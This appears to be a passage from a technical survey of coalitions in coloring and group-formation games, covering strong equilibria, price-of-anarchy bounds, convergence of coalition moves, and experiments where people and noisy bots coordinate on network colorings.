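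Each of the 16 agents gains 1, but no group could gain by moving alone. A gains only if C leaves channel 3, C and D gain only if B leaves channel 2, and B gains only if A and D leave channel 1.

The network has 24 conflicts before the move and 24 after it:

| Where the conflicts are | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Between A and D | 16 | 0 |
| Between members and anchors on channel 2 | 4 | 12 |
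| Between members and anchors on channel 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 24 | 24 |

The coalition removes 16 internal conflicts and gains 16 in total, so, by the identity, Φ doesn't change. Sixteen is also the fewest conflicts a coalition of this size would have to remove. Only four anchors lose, the second and third on the lists for channels 2 and 3. Each goes from no conflicts before the move to four after it.

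### Why no coloring has fewer than 24 conflicts

The starting coloring is a best coloring if no other has fewer than 24 conflicts. The anchors are there to make this provable by hand. Gogoi assumes that a better coloring exists and derives a contradiction. With three channels, the argument goes as follows:

1. **The anchors keep separate channels.** Each set has 25 anchors. A conflict affects at most one anchor per set, so with fewer than 24 conflicts, each set has an anchor without any. These three anchors interfere with each other, so they are on different channels. Every other anchor interferes with two of them and must avoid both of their channels, which leaves only the channel of its own set. We can therefore number the channels as in the original coloring.
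2. **Each member has only two sensible channels.** These are its channels before and after the move. On the remaining channel, it would conflict with at least six anchors. On its two sensible channels, it has at most 11 neighbors in total, so one of them has at most five. Moving any member from its bad channel to the better of these two reduces the number of conflicts, and repeating this leaves all members on sensible channels.
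3. **Count the conflicts of A and B.** Let x be the number of agents in A on channel 1, y the number of agents in B on channel 1, and z the number of pairs with the same number, such as A1 and B1, that are both on channel 1. The conflicts between A and B, and between these groups and the anchors, number xy − z + 3(4 − x) + (4 − y).
4. **Add the conflicts of C.** If all of C used channel 2, it would have 2(4 − y) conflicts, because each agent in B interferes with two agents in C. Moving an agent in C to channel 3 saves at most one conflict, and only if the agent in A with the same number is on channel 1 and the one in B is on channel 2. There are x − z such cases. At least 2(4 − y) − (x − z) conflicts therefore remain. Together with step 3, this makes at least 24 − 4x − 3y + xy, and z drops out.
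5. **Add the conflicts of D.** Each agent in D has a choice between channels 1 and 2. If the agent in B with the same number is on channel 1, the two options cause x + y − 1 and 7 − y conflicts. Otherwise they cause x + y and 6 − y. Gogoi counts the smaller number in each case.

Both x and y lie between 0 and 4, which leaves only 25 cases. The table gives the smallest possible number of conflicts according to this count:

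| Agents in A on channel 1 | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 | y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| x = 1 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 26 | 24 |
| x = 2 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 24 |
| x = 3 | 24 | 27 | 28 | 27 | 24 |
| x = 4 | 24 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 24 |

No entry is below 24, so the better coloring can't exist. The coloring before the move has x = 4 and y = 0, and the one after it has x = 0 and y = 4, so both are best colorings.

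Gogoi's example and the result of Garuglieri and colleagues together show that the smallest coalition that can break a best coloring has between 8 and 16 members. Gogoi doesn't claim that 16 is the minimum.

It also leaves open whether every max-k-cut game on an unweighted network has a strong equilibrium, and whether at least one of the game's best colorings is always a strong equilibrium. The counterexample doesn't rule out either possibility, because the coloring after the move is a strong equilibrium. The agents in B and C have no conflicts left, so they have no reason to join a coalition. An agent in A or D has three conflicts, and would have three with B on channel 1 or at least six with anchors on the other channel. The few anchors with conflicts have four each, but would have at least 22 on any other channel. A planner maximizing welfare could therefore avoid the problem in this network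 by picking a best coloring that is also a strong equilibrium.

### How much welfare a strong equilibrium can lose

A coloring can resist coalitions and still be suboptimal. Suppose two channels are available and four access points in a row, each interfering only with its immediate neighbors, use channels 1, 2, 2, 1. The outer two already have their highest possible payoff, so they won't join a coalition. Neither of the middle two gains by switching alone, and if both switch, they conflict with each other and with the outer two. The coloring is therefore a strong equilibrium with two conflict-free edges. Alternating channels would give three, so the price of anarchy is at least 3/2.

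Feldman and Friedler prove that two colors can't do worse than this. For k colors and coalitions of up to q agents, their limit on the price of anarchy is

(k − z/(2(k−1))) / (k−1), where z = (q−1)/(n−1).

With q = 1 this is the old limit of k/(k−1) for Nash equilibria. For strong equilibria, q = n and z = 1. Gourvès and Monnot had given a lower limit for these in 2010, but their proof contained an error. Their worst examples are still valid, which leaves a gap for three or more colors:

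| Colors | Worst Nash equilibrium | Worst known strong equilibrium | Proven limit for strong equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.375 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.28 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.095 |

Coalitions must be very large to improve the guarantee much. With two colors and 101 agents, the upper bound on the price of anarchy is 1.95 if up to 11 agents can cooperate and 1.75 if up to 51 can. Even if the largest coalition grows almost in proportion to the network, such as n^0.99, the price of anarchy can approach 2. The ring of four is a favorable case because two cooperating agents are enough to restore full welfare. Coalitions help more when agents want to match and all have the same k labels, because the bound then falls from k to 2 − 1/k.

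### When no outcome resists every coalition

Some games, such as the agreement game on the octahedron, have no strong equilibrium. In *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) propose minimizing coalitions' incentive to deviate instead. A coordinator draws everyone's choices at random from a joint plan. Each joint move by a coalition has an average expected gain per member, and a plan that makes the largest of these averages as small as possible is a *minimum average-strong equilibrium*. Such a plan always exists.

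The Prisoner's Dilemma shows that a game can lack a strong equilibrium. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. A cooperating player always gains by switching to defection, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they both gain by switching to cooperation together.

For these payoffs, the best plan is to flip a coin to decide which player defects while the other cooperates. A player who always defects instead gains 0.2 half the time, or 0.1 on average. If both always cooperate, their total rises from 1 to 1.2, also a gain of 0.1 each. No plan can reduce the largest average gain below 0.1. If both players defected, they could gain 0.4 each by both cooperating instead.

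A coalition's average gain can be positive even when one member loses, so using the average assumes that members can share their gains. A strong equilibrium only has to rule out moves in which every member gains. Liu and colleagues show that minimizing the smallest gain within a coalition, which would be closer to that definition, is computationally intractable even in small games.

The average version is also hard, but how hard depends on the network's structure. Liu and colleagues draw an edge between two agents if both affect the payoff of some agent. In a coloring game, this connects agents up to two steps apart. Their algorithm takes time exponential in the *treewidth* of this graph, a measure of how far it is from being a tree, rather than in the number of agents. Under a standard assumption about how hard logic puzzles are, no algorithm can avoid this exponential dependence. Finding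 such a plan is therefore practical for a long row of access points, where the treewidth is 2, but not for a large building where almost every access point interferes with every other.

### Groups that share one goal

Access points with the same owner can cooperate even if not all of them gain. Pearce and Tambe, in *Quality Guarantees on k-Optimal Solutions for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, study teams of agents that all want to maximize the same total reward. They call a solution *k-optimal* if no change by k or fewer agents can raise the total. Here we call it q-optimal, since k is the number of colors. Bowring, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *On K-optimal Distributed Constraint Optimization Algorithms*, note that finding the best solution is often impractical in large or low-bandwidth networks, so a guarantee for q-optimal solutions is useful.

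In the row of four with channels 1, 2, 2, 1, the last two access points could swap channels to make the channels alternate. One would gain 1 and the other nothing, so a selfish pair wouldn't swap, but a team would. A team would have no reason to make the move in Gogoi's network, because it leaves the total unchanged. For a team, the best coloring is stable by definition, whatever the size of the groups that can move.

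If every edge has a reward that depends on the choices at its two ends and is never negative, a q-optimal solution has at least

(q−1) / (2n−q−1)

of the best possible total. To see why, suppose a group of q agents switched to their choices in the best solution. Edges inside the group would then have their value from the best solution, edges with no end in the group would keep their current value, and the rest would be worth at least 0. Since the switch can't raise the total, the current value of all edges that touch the group must be at least the best solution's value for the edges inside it. We can add up this inequality over all groups of q agents. Every edge touches (2n−q−1)/(q−1) times as many groups as it lies inside, which gives the bound.

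With 101 agents, the best total is at most 199 times the current one if pairs can move, 19 times if groups of up to 11 can, and 3 times if groups of up to 51 can. If all 101 can move together, the current total is the best possible. Each limit is 1 less than the corresponding limit for selfish coalitions in the agreement game with individual lists of labels. The limits hold for any nonnegative rewards, so they are weak for particular games. In the max-k-cut game, a q-optimal coloring is also a Nash equilibrium, because any single agent's gain would raise the team's total. The best total is therefore at most k/(k−1) times the current one, even if only single agents can move.

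## Coalitions when agents form groups freely

A Wi-Fi band has a fixed number of channels, but people can always start another chat group. Kleinberg and Ligett study this freedom to form groups with a model of gossip. Two people who share personal news also pass on what they have heard from others, so the news reaches everyone connected to them through a chain of such contacts. People benefit when their news reaches their friends and suffer when it reaches their enemies, so they have to consider who else their contacts talk to.

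Ducoffe and colleagues treat this as a coloring game in which a color is a group and each agent belongs to one group. Every pair of agents has a weight, which can be positive, zero or negative, and

payoff of v = sum of the weights between v and the other members of its group.

Enemies have a weight of −∞ and never share a group. An agent on its own gets a payoff of 0. Up to q agents may move together into one group, existing or new, if each of them strictly gains. An outcome is *q-stable* if no such move is possible. This condition is slightly weaker than q-strong equilibrium, which also requires that no coalition of up to q agents can gain by moving into several different groups.

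In the simplest case, every two agents who are not enemies are friends with a weight of 1, so an agent's payoff is the size of its group minus 1. This is the game of Panagopoulou and Spirakis with every payoff reduced by 1, so a strong equilibrium always exists. However, agents may take a long time to reach a stable outcome, and larger coalitions can make this take much longer.

### Why the moves end

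Ducoffe and colleagues show that the moves end by listing the group sizes from largest to smallest and ordering the lists like words in a dictionary, so the first difference between two lists decides which comes later. Suppose a coalition's move creates a group of size p. Every member gained, so each came from a group smaller than p, and the group they joined was also smaller than p. Groups of size p or more therefore stay as they were, and there is one more group of size p. The new list comes later in the order, so no list can occur twice.

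For example, suppose 17 friends are in groups of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1. One person from each group of four joins the one who is alone, giving groups of 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Each mover's payoff rises from 3 to 4, and the list moves up because 5 is larger than 4.

This argument works for coalitions of any size. It limits the number of moves to one less than the number of *integer partitions* of n, which are the ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers. Ten has 42 partitions, so ten agents make at most 41 moves. For 100 agents the limit is about 190 million, far below the earlier limit of 2¹⁰⁰.

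Having enemies can only shorten the longest sequence, because any sequence possible with enemies is also possible without them. Finding the longest sequence therefore requires studying only agents who are all friends. These agents always end up in a single group, and only the group sizes matter along the way.

### Single agents and pairs

If agents move one at a time and all start alone, the longest sequence has

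2 · C(m+1, 3) + m·r moves,

where n = m(m+1)/2 + r with r between 0 and m, and C(m+1, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from m + 1. For ten agents, m = 4 and r = 0, so the longest sequence has 20 moves. Here is one such sequence, where each digit is the size of a group, except for the final 10, which is a single group of ten:

1111111111 → 211111111 → 22111111 → 31111111 → 3211111 → 322111 → 331111 → 421111 → 42211 → 43111 → 4321 → 5221 → 5311 → 6211 → 622 → 631 → 721 → 811 → 82 → 91 → 10

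Nine moves would have been enough if everybody had joined the same group from the start.

The formula comes from a way of comparing integer partitions. One partition *dominates* another if, for every k, its k largest parts add up to at least as much as the other's k largest parts. An agent that moves alone joins a group at least as large as the one it leaves, so the new partition dominates the old one. Conversely, if all agents are friends, single moves can take them from any partition to any other that dominates it. The longest sequence of moves is therefore as long as the longest chain of partitions in which each dominates the one before. Greene and Kleitman calculated this length in 1986.

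For large n, the formula grows like (2n)^(3/2)/3, or about 0.94 · n^(3/2). For 5,050 agents, the longest sequence has 333,300 moves. Ducoffe and colleagues originally gave the factor as two thirds, which doesn't match their own formula. Bermond, Chaintreau and colleagues give the correct figure in *How long does it take for all users in a social network* (2018). They also show that agents follow a longest sequence if they always choose a move that raises welfare as little as possible.

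Allowing pairs to move together doesn't lengthen the longest sequence of moves. If two agents join a group at least as large as one of the groups they leave, they could move one after the other instead. Otherwise, a single agent can produce the same group sizes. For example, if two agents leave different groups of four to join a group of three, the sizes change from 4, 4, 3 to 5, 3, 3. One agent moving from one group of four to the other would produce the same sizes.

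When some agents are enemies, single agents can make at most n(α−1)/2 moves, where α is the size of the largest conflict-free set. The same limit holds for pairs, because their moves also raise welfare by at least 2. Bermond and colleagues show that sequences with lengths of this order exist as long as α grows no faster than √n. One of them had conjectured a smaller limit, n√α. In their smallest example, ten agents are divided into four sets of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and agents in the same set are enemies. No group can then have more than four members, but the agents can still make the first ten moves of the sequence above.

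### What changes with three or four agents

Larger coalitions can leave others worse off. As in the agreement game, the movers' combined gain counts each new tie between two of them twice. The change in welfare is therefore twice the movers' gain minus twice the number of new ties among them. When q friends move into one group, they gain at least q in total and form at most q(q−1)/2 new ties, so

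change in welfare ≥ 2q − q(q−1) = q(3−q).

So welfare rises by at least 2 when one or two agents move, may stay the same when three move, and can fall by 4 when four move. In the example with 17 friends, the four movers gain 1 each and the person they join gains 4, but the 12 people left behind lose 1 each.

Welfare is therefore a potential function for q = 1 and 2, but not for larger coalitions. For q = 3, another function of the group sizes still limits the number of moves to the order of n³. This approach fails for q = 4, where Kleinberg and Ligett prove that if a potential function sums a value for each group that depends only on the group's size, that value must at least double with each additional member.

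Their result alone doesn't show that long sequences exist, and earlier researchers had conjectured a polynomial limit on sequence length for every fixed q. Ducoffe and colleagues disproved the conjecture by constructing very long sequences for q = 4. From groups of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, a single agent could reach 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1 in one move. If four agents first move together, the sizes become 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Single agents can then reach the same result in three more moves, through 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 5, 4, 4, 2, 2, so this route takes four moves instead of one.

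To make the sequence much longer, they use moves that prepare for one another. Suppose four agents from groups of 19 join a group of 16 to make a group of 20. This leaves four groups of 18, which the next coalition can use to make a group of 19, and so on. Ten such moves create groups of 20, 19, and so on down to 11. Afterwards there are exactly as many groups of each size from 11 to 16 as before. Only the numbers at the two ends of the range have changed:

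| Group size | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 to 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the number of groups | +1 | −3 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +3 | −1 | −1 |

Agents can repeat this *cascade* one size lower, then one lower again, and most of the changes cancel again. A few single moves correct what remains, and the result can serve as one step of a longer cascade. In an example by Bermond and colleagues, the first cascade has 16 moves, and the next four levels repeat the level before them 14, 7, 5 and 3 times, for a total of 23,520 coalition moves. From the third level on, each new level multiplies the number of moves but needs only one more group of each size at the start.

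For q = 3, a similar construction takes three groups of size p − 1 and one of size p − 3 at a time, and its cascades have four levels. If L is the size of the largest groups, the number of steps at each level is proportional to L, so there are about L⁴ moves. The number of agents, n, is proportional to L², so the number of moves grows at least like n².

| Largest coalition, q | Longest sequence is at least | And at most |
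|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | about 0.94 · n^(3/2) | the same |
| 3 | of order n² | of order n³ |
| 4 or more | of order n^(c·log₂ n), with c about 1/27 | about the number of integer partitions of n |

The journal version of *How long does it take for all users in a social network* states the same limits for one or two agents and for four or more.

The function in the last row grows faster than any polynomial, but only slowly at first. Leaving constant factors aside, n^(log₂ n/27) doesn't exceed n² until there are more than 2⁵⁴ agents, about 18 quadrillion. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a real community would wait unreasonably long. It also concerns only the worst order of moves. Ducoffe and colleagues leave open whether a well-chosen order could avoid the long sequences, and whether finding a 4-stable outcome is PLS-complete.

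### When links replace groups

These guarantees assume that agents move from group to group. In Kleinberg and Ligett's original model, people make and drop individual links, and best responses can cycle even if all friends are worth the same. Suppose E belongs to a large group, A is linked to E, and C and D are linked to each other.

1. E drops A and links to C, which also brings D into the group.
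2. D wants to avoid somebody in the group and drops C.
3. A has meanwhile become free to link to B, so E now prefers A and B to C alone, and drops C for A.
4. B wants to avoid somebody in the group and drops A, and C and D link up again.

To avoid this cycle, Kleinberg and Ligett move one person at a time into a group at least as large as that person's current group. This process ends in a stable network after at most about n² steps.

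Links also let two people merge their groups without anyone else's consent. In an example by Kleinberg and Ligett, Anna and Bob have a strong tie, as do Claire and Daniel. Bob and Daniel are enemies, and all other pairs have weak ties. Anna must end up with Bob and Claire with Daniel, in separate groups. But Anna and Claire then gain by talking to each other, which carries Bob's news to Daniel. If people can only change groups, this arrangement is stable, because neither Anna nor Claire would give up her strong tie for weak ones.

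### Groups that rotate forever

With unequal weights, two agents moving together can prevent a stable outcome even if nobody can merge groups. Ducoffe and colleagues show this with six agents, here called three hosts and three guests. The hosts are enemies of each other, so each has a separate group. The guests value each other at 2, and their ties to the hosts are as follows:

| | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 |
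|---|---|---|---|
| Guest A | 4 | enemy | 3 |
| Guest B | 3 | 4 | enemy |
| Guest C | enemy | 3 | 4 |

Every guest would like both a favorite host and another guest's company, but only two guests can be with any host. The guest left alone can always tempt one of the other two away:

| A is with | B is with | C is with | Payoffs of A, B, C | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | Host 1 | Host 3 | 6, 5, 4 | B and C go to host 2 |
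| Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 2 | 4, 6, 5 | A and C go to host 3 |
| Host 3 | Host 2 | Host 3 | 5, 4, 6 | A and B go to host 1, back to the start |

Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium because no guest gains by moving alone. None of them is 2-stable, and no other outcome is either. For instance, if each guest is with a different host, B gains by joining A at host 1.

The earlier calculation for pairs fails here because the new tie between the two movers is worth more than 1. The tie is worth 2 and each mover gains only 1, so welfare stays at 26 throughout the rotation. Two different positive weights, rather than three, are enough to rule out a 2-stable outcome. Ducoffe and colleagues construct such a game with 12 agents by replacing each host with three people, and they show that any two positive weights will work.

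### Eighteen agents that three can always disturb

If the weights take only one positive value, a 2-stable outcome always exists, even when some pairs are indifferent or mildly dislike each other. The tie between two agents who move together is then never worth more than the smallest gain either can make, so every move raises welfare, and the agents settle after at most about n² moves. The same reasoning works for larger coalitions if the friendship network has no loop of q or fewer agents.

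Coalitions of three can prevent a stable outcome even if all weights are 1, 0 or −∞. Ducoffe and colleagues prove this with 18 agents: four families of three, four connectors and two visitors. The members of a family are friends with each other and enemies of the other families. The families stand in a circle, with a connector between each family and the next:

- Connector P can join family 1 or 2, Q can join 2 or 3, R can join 3 or 4, and S can join 4 or 1.
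- Each connector is friends with everybody in the first of its two families, but is indifferent to one member of the second.
- Connectors next to each other in the circle are friends, and opposite ones are enemies.
- Visitor X can join family 1 or 3, and visitor Y can join family 2 or 4. Both are friends with everybody in those families and with all the connectors, but they are enemies of each other.

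Suppose P, S and X are with family 1, Q and Y with family 2, and R with family 3. S gets 4, two from family 1 and one each from P and X. If R, S and Y join family 4 together, S gets 5, three from the family and one each from R and Y. R's payoff rises from 3 to 4 and Y's from 4 to 5. The groups then keep rotating in the same way:

| With family 1 | With family 2 | With family 3 | With family 4 | Next move |
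|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, S, X | Q, Y | R | nobody | R, S and Y go to family 4 |
| P, X | Q | nobody | R, S, Y | Q, R and X go to family 3 |
| P | nobody | Q, R, X | S, Y | P, Q and Y go to family 2 |
| nobody | P, Q, Y | R, X | S | P, S and X go to family 1, back to the start |

To rule out the remaining outcomes, Ducoffe and colleagues show that in any 3-stable outcome each family would have to stay together, each connector would have to be with one of its families, and some family would have to host both its connectors and a visitor. But then some group of at most three agents can always gain by moving, so no outcome is 3-stable. The four indifferent pairs are essential, because without pairs of weight 0 a stable outcome exists for coalitions of any size.

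The same team worked out how large coalitions can be before stability is no longer guaranteed:

| Weights that occur | Largest coalition for which a stable outcome always exists |
|---|---|
| Enemies and one positive value | Any size |
| Enemies, zero and one positive value | 2 |
| Enemies and two or more positive values | 1 |
| No negative values, or no positive values | Any size |

In the last row, either everybody can join one group or everybody can stay alone. Making dislikes finite doesn't restore the guarantee in general. Even if every pair has a weight of 1 or −1, some games have no outcome that resists all coalitions of up to six agents.

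When feelings are one-sided, there may be no Nash equilibrium. Kleinberg and Ligett describe four people, X, A, B and C, who all like each other except that A can't stand B, B can't stand C, and C can't stand A. If X is with A, then B joins them and A leaves. C then joins and drives out B, and A returns and drives out C, so X is with A again and the cycle repeats.

### Telling whether a stable outcome exists

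Ducoffe and colleagues prove that, for any q and any fixed set of weights that includes enemies, either every game has a q-stable outcome or it is NP-hard to decide whether a particular network's game has one.

Their proof uses a single unstable game to build a test for an NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether a network in which all pairs are either friends or enemies contains a set of at least c agents with no enemies among them. They remove agents from the unstable game one at a time until removing some agent, x, would leave a game with a stable outcome. They then connect x to the network and make x a friend of everybody there. By adding further friends to both parts, they adjust the payoffs so that x leaves the unstable game for good only if the network contains such a set. If it does, x joins that set and the combined game has a stable outcome. If it doesn't, x stays in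 the unstable game and the combined game has no stable outcome.

### What coalitions do for welfare

Coalitions can also help agents escape very bad outcomes. Suppose A and B are friends in different groups, A with C and B with D. A is indifferent to C, and B to D, but C is B's enemy and D is A's. Neither A nor B can join the other, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which everybody gets 0. If A and B start a new group together, each gets 1. The price of anarchy is therefore infinite for q = 1 but not for q = 2. Agents who all start alone can't reach this equilibrium by single moves, since every such move raises welfare above 0.

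Ducoffe and colleagues show that when pairs can move together, the price of anarchy is at most on the order of Δ₊, the largest number of friends any agent has. If each friendship is worth 1, a counting argument gives a bound of 2Δ₊. In a 2-stable outcome, two friends can't both have a payoff of 0, because they would start a group together. Every friendship therefore involves at least one agent with a payoff of 1 or more. Each such agent has at most Δ₊ friendships, so welfare is at least the number of friendships divided by Δ₊. The best possible welfare is at most twice the number of friendships.

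When all pairs are either friends or enemies, Kleinberg and Ligett give a limit that falls as q rises. Consider a group of c people in the best outcome, where c is at least q. In a q-stable outcome, at least one of any q of them must already have a payoff of q − 1, or those q people would form their own group. All but q − 1 of the c people therefore have at least q − 1, and the rest have at least q − 2, q − 3, and so on down to 0. The comparison with the best outcome is least favorable when c = n, which gives

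price of anarchy ≤ n(n−1) / ((q−1)(n − q/2)).

The table shows this limit for 100 agents, along with examples of how much welfare they can actually lose:

| Largest coalition, q | Price of anarchy in an example | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 100 |
| 4 | 8 | 33.7 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 11.6 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2 |

The first two examples are grids in which people are friends only if they share a row or column. With two rows of 50, grouping people by column is stable against deviations by pairs and gives everybody a payoff of 1, while grouping them by row would give everybody 49. When people are only friends or enemies, this example is just as bad if agents move alone, so allowing pairs to move together greatly improves the worst case only if some pairs are indifferent or have finite negative weights. With finite dislikes or several positive weights, the worst-case loss can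 stay proportional to n for any fixed q.

The outcome with the highest welfare may not survive larger coalitions. If all pairs are friends or enemies, it always resists coalitions of one or two agents, because any move that benefited them would raise welfare, which is already at its maximum. Three agents can leave it, but only for another outcome with the same welfare. Suppose A, B and C are friends with each other, and each also has one friend who is an enemy of the other two. If each pairs up with that friend, all six agents get a payoff of 1, and welfare is 6. If A, B and C form their own group instead, they get 2 each and the other three get 0, so welfare is still 6. Since such moves must end, at least one outcome with the highest welfare is always 3-stable.

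When coalitions of four can form, the best outcome may not be stable. In Kleinberg and Ligett's example, which Bermond and colleagues also use, four people in the middle are all friends, and each has two more friends who are also friends with each other. All other pairs are enemies. In the best outcome, each of the four forms a group with their two other friends, so everybody gets 2 and welfare is 24. But the four can raise their payoffs to 3 by forming their own group, which leaves the other eight with 1 each. Welfare falls to 20, and this is the only outcome that is stable against coalitions of four. The loss factor of 24/20 = 1.2 is the largest that Kleinberg and Ligett know of for the best stable outcome, but they have no tight upper bound.

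Allowing larger coalitions improves the guaranteed worst case but can make the best outcome unstable. With only friends and enemies, q = 3 is the largest coalition size that guarantees both a polynomial number of moves and a stable best outcome. A planner can't easily avoid this trade-off, because even approximating the best welfare to within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for every ε between 0 and 1.

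### Belonging to several groups

People can usually join more than one chat group. Ducoffe and colleagues extend the model by letting each agent belong to up to g groups, with a payoff that depends on how many groups it shares with each of the others. When agents move one at a time, each move still raises welfare, so a Nash equilibrium always exists.

A stable outcome exists for coalitions of any size when each agent joins one group and every pair of agents are either friends or enemies. But when each agent joins two groups, some networks have no 3-stable outcome if sharing a second group with the same friend adds very little to the payoff.

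The proof recreates the indifferent pairs of the 18-agent example using only friends and enemies. Each such pair becomes a pair of friends with a large set of other friends in common. Both agents use one of their two memberships to join these friends, so they share a group. Sharing a second group is worth almost nothing to them, so they choose their second group as if they were indifferent to each other. Agents without an indifferent partner get their own sets of friends and also use one membership to join them. The remaining memberships then reproduce the rotation among the four families.

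Letting agents join more groups doesn't reliably produce stability when weights can vary. Ducoffe and colleagues show that networks can alternate between stability and instability in any pattern as g, the number of groups per agent, increases. For example, a network may have a 2-stable outcome with one or three groups per agent but none with two.

Additional memberships can still improve welfare. The best possible welfare never falls when g, the number of groups each agent can join, rises, because agents can leave the new memberships unused. If all weights are positive or −∞ and sharing more than one group with the same agent adds nothing, the price of anarchy for outcomes that n agents reach when they start alone is at most proportional to 1 + 2n/g. For 100 agents, this expression falls from 201 with one group each to 21 with ten.

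## Experiments with people and language-model agents

Most experiments test whether people, simple programs or language models can find a proper coloring together when each sees only part of the network. The participants usually share one goal, so these experiments test coordination rather than the selfish play assumed in the theory, where agents change color only when this raises their own payoff.

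### Thirty-eight students and six networks

In *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006) had students color networks of 38 nodes, with one student at each node. In all, 55 students took part in two sessions. They sat at separate screens and could change color at any time, but they couldn't talk to each other. Each trial lasted up to five minutes, and the number of colors was always the chromatic number.

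Four of the networks were rings, three of which had extra links. The other two grew by *preferential attachment*, in which each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many neighbors. This produces a few highly connected hubs.

| Network | Colors | Most neighbors | Average distance in links | Trials solved | Average time in seconds | Color changes by a simple algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
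| Plain ring | 2 | 2 | 9.8 | 5 of 6 | 144 | 378 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 4 | 5.6 | 7 of 7 | 121 | 687 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 7 | 3.3 | 6 of 6 | 66 | 8,265 |
| Ring with two "leaders" | 2 | 19 | 2.3 | 7 of 7 | 41 | 8,797 |
| Hubs, 2 links per new node | 3 | 13 | 2.6 | 2 of 6 | 220 | 1,744 |
| Hubs, 3 links per new node | 4 | 22 | 2.1 | 4 of 6 | 155 | 4,703 |

The average times count each unsolved trial as 300 seconds. The students solved 31 of the 38 trials, half of them within 44 seconds. They had far fewer colors than the Greedy and Frugal rules require. On the ring with two leaders, Frugal agents would need 20 colors, but the students solved all seven trials with two.

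Students colored the rings faster when extra links were added, even though the links gave them more neighbors whose colors they had to avoid. On a plain ring with two colors, a student who switches to resolve a conflict with one neighbor creates a conflict with the other. The conflict moves around the ring until it meets another one and both disappear. Kearns and colleagues suggest that extra links help by shortening the distance a conflict has to travel. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because the networks with hubs also had short distances and took the longest to color.

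The algorithm in the last column repeatedly picks a random agent that has a conflict and gives it a color that none of its neighbors has or, if no such color exists, a random color. Extra links made the rings harder for this algorithm. One likely reason the students' results differed is that they didn't choose at random when no color was free. On 39 exit surveys, they wrote that they tried to avoid conflicts with well-connected neighbors, who presumably had the fewest colors to switch to.

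### When seeing more makes the task harder

Kearns and colleagues also varied what the students could see, giving everyone in a trial the same view. In some trials, students saw only their own color and their neighbors' colors. In others, they also saw how many neighbors each neighbor had, and in a third group of trials they saw the whole network.

On the rings, students finished faster when they had more information. Each ring has exactly two proper colorings, and one becomes the other if everybody switches colors. Students with a local view often moved toward one coloring and then back toward the other, while students who saw the whole ring quickly settled on one.

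On the networks with hubs, students took longer when they had more information. They failed all four trials with the full view but solved six of the eight with one of the two local views. The full-view trials therefore account for much of the poor record on these networks. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the complex, fast-changing picture overwhelmed the students or distracted them from their own neighbors. Four trials is a small sample, but the upward trend in time across all three views was also statistically significant.

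### Bots that make deliberate mistakes

Students sometimes created a conflict even though they had a free color. Kearns and colleagues counted 181 such moves, and many students said they wanted to shake up a network that seemed stuck. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether a few programs that make such moves on purpose can help a group of people coordinate.

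The 230 sessions involved 4,000 people recruited online. Each network had 20 nodes, some of them hubs, and needed three colors. The players saw only their neighbors' colors and had five minutes. Each could earn a bonus of up to $3, which shrank the longer the group took to find a proper coloring. If the group failed, nobody got a bonus.

In most sessions, three bots replaced three of the people, and the other 17 people didn't know this. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot switched to the color that was rarest among its neighbors, or kept its color if that was already the rarest. But with a probability of 0%, 10% or 30%, it picked one of the three colors at random. At 10%, this happened about once every 15 seconds. The bots were at the three nodes with the most neighbors, at the three with the fewest, or at random nodes.

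Without bots, groups of 20 people solved the coloring game in 20 of 30 sessions, with a median time of 232 seconds. When bots with 10% noise were placed at the best-connected nodes, groups solved it in 17 of 20 sessions, and the median time fell to 103 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of noise and position differed significantly from the sessions without bots.

With nine combinations tested, the one success (p = 0.015) could be luck, but a joint test of all the groups also found a difference (p = 0.024). Shirado and Christakis then ran 20 more sessions with 340 new players who knew which nodes were bots. Solution times did not differ significantly from those in the sessions with hidden bots.

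The bots helped because groups without them often got stuck in an equilibrium. In one session, every player already had a color that was as rare as possible among their neighbors, yet a conflict remained, much as on the ring of four with channels 1, 1, 2, 2. Somebody had to make things worse for a moment. The noise level affected such deadlocks in different ways when the bots were at the best-connected nodes:

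- With no noise, the bots reduced the number of conflicts, but deadlocked conflicts lasted longer.
- With 10% noise, there were fewer conflicts and the deadlocks were shorter.
- With 30% noise, the deadlocks were shorter but there were more conflicts overall.

Bots with 10% noise also changed how people played. Well-connected people made more moves that increased their own conflicts, and people at the edge of the network made fewer. Deadlocks became shorter even between people who had no bot as a neighbor. The effect was strongest in networks with few proper colorings. Players were slightly less satisfied with their neighbors when the bots were noisier.

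In another 20 sessions, Shirado and Christakis replaced the bots with three well-connected nodes whose colors were fixed to match a known proper coloring. These sessions did about as well as those with the 10% bots, but someone had to find the proper coloring in advance. With only 20 sessions of each kind, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

### Language models that exchange messages

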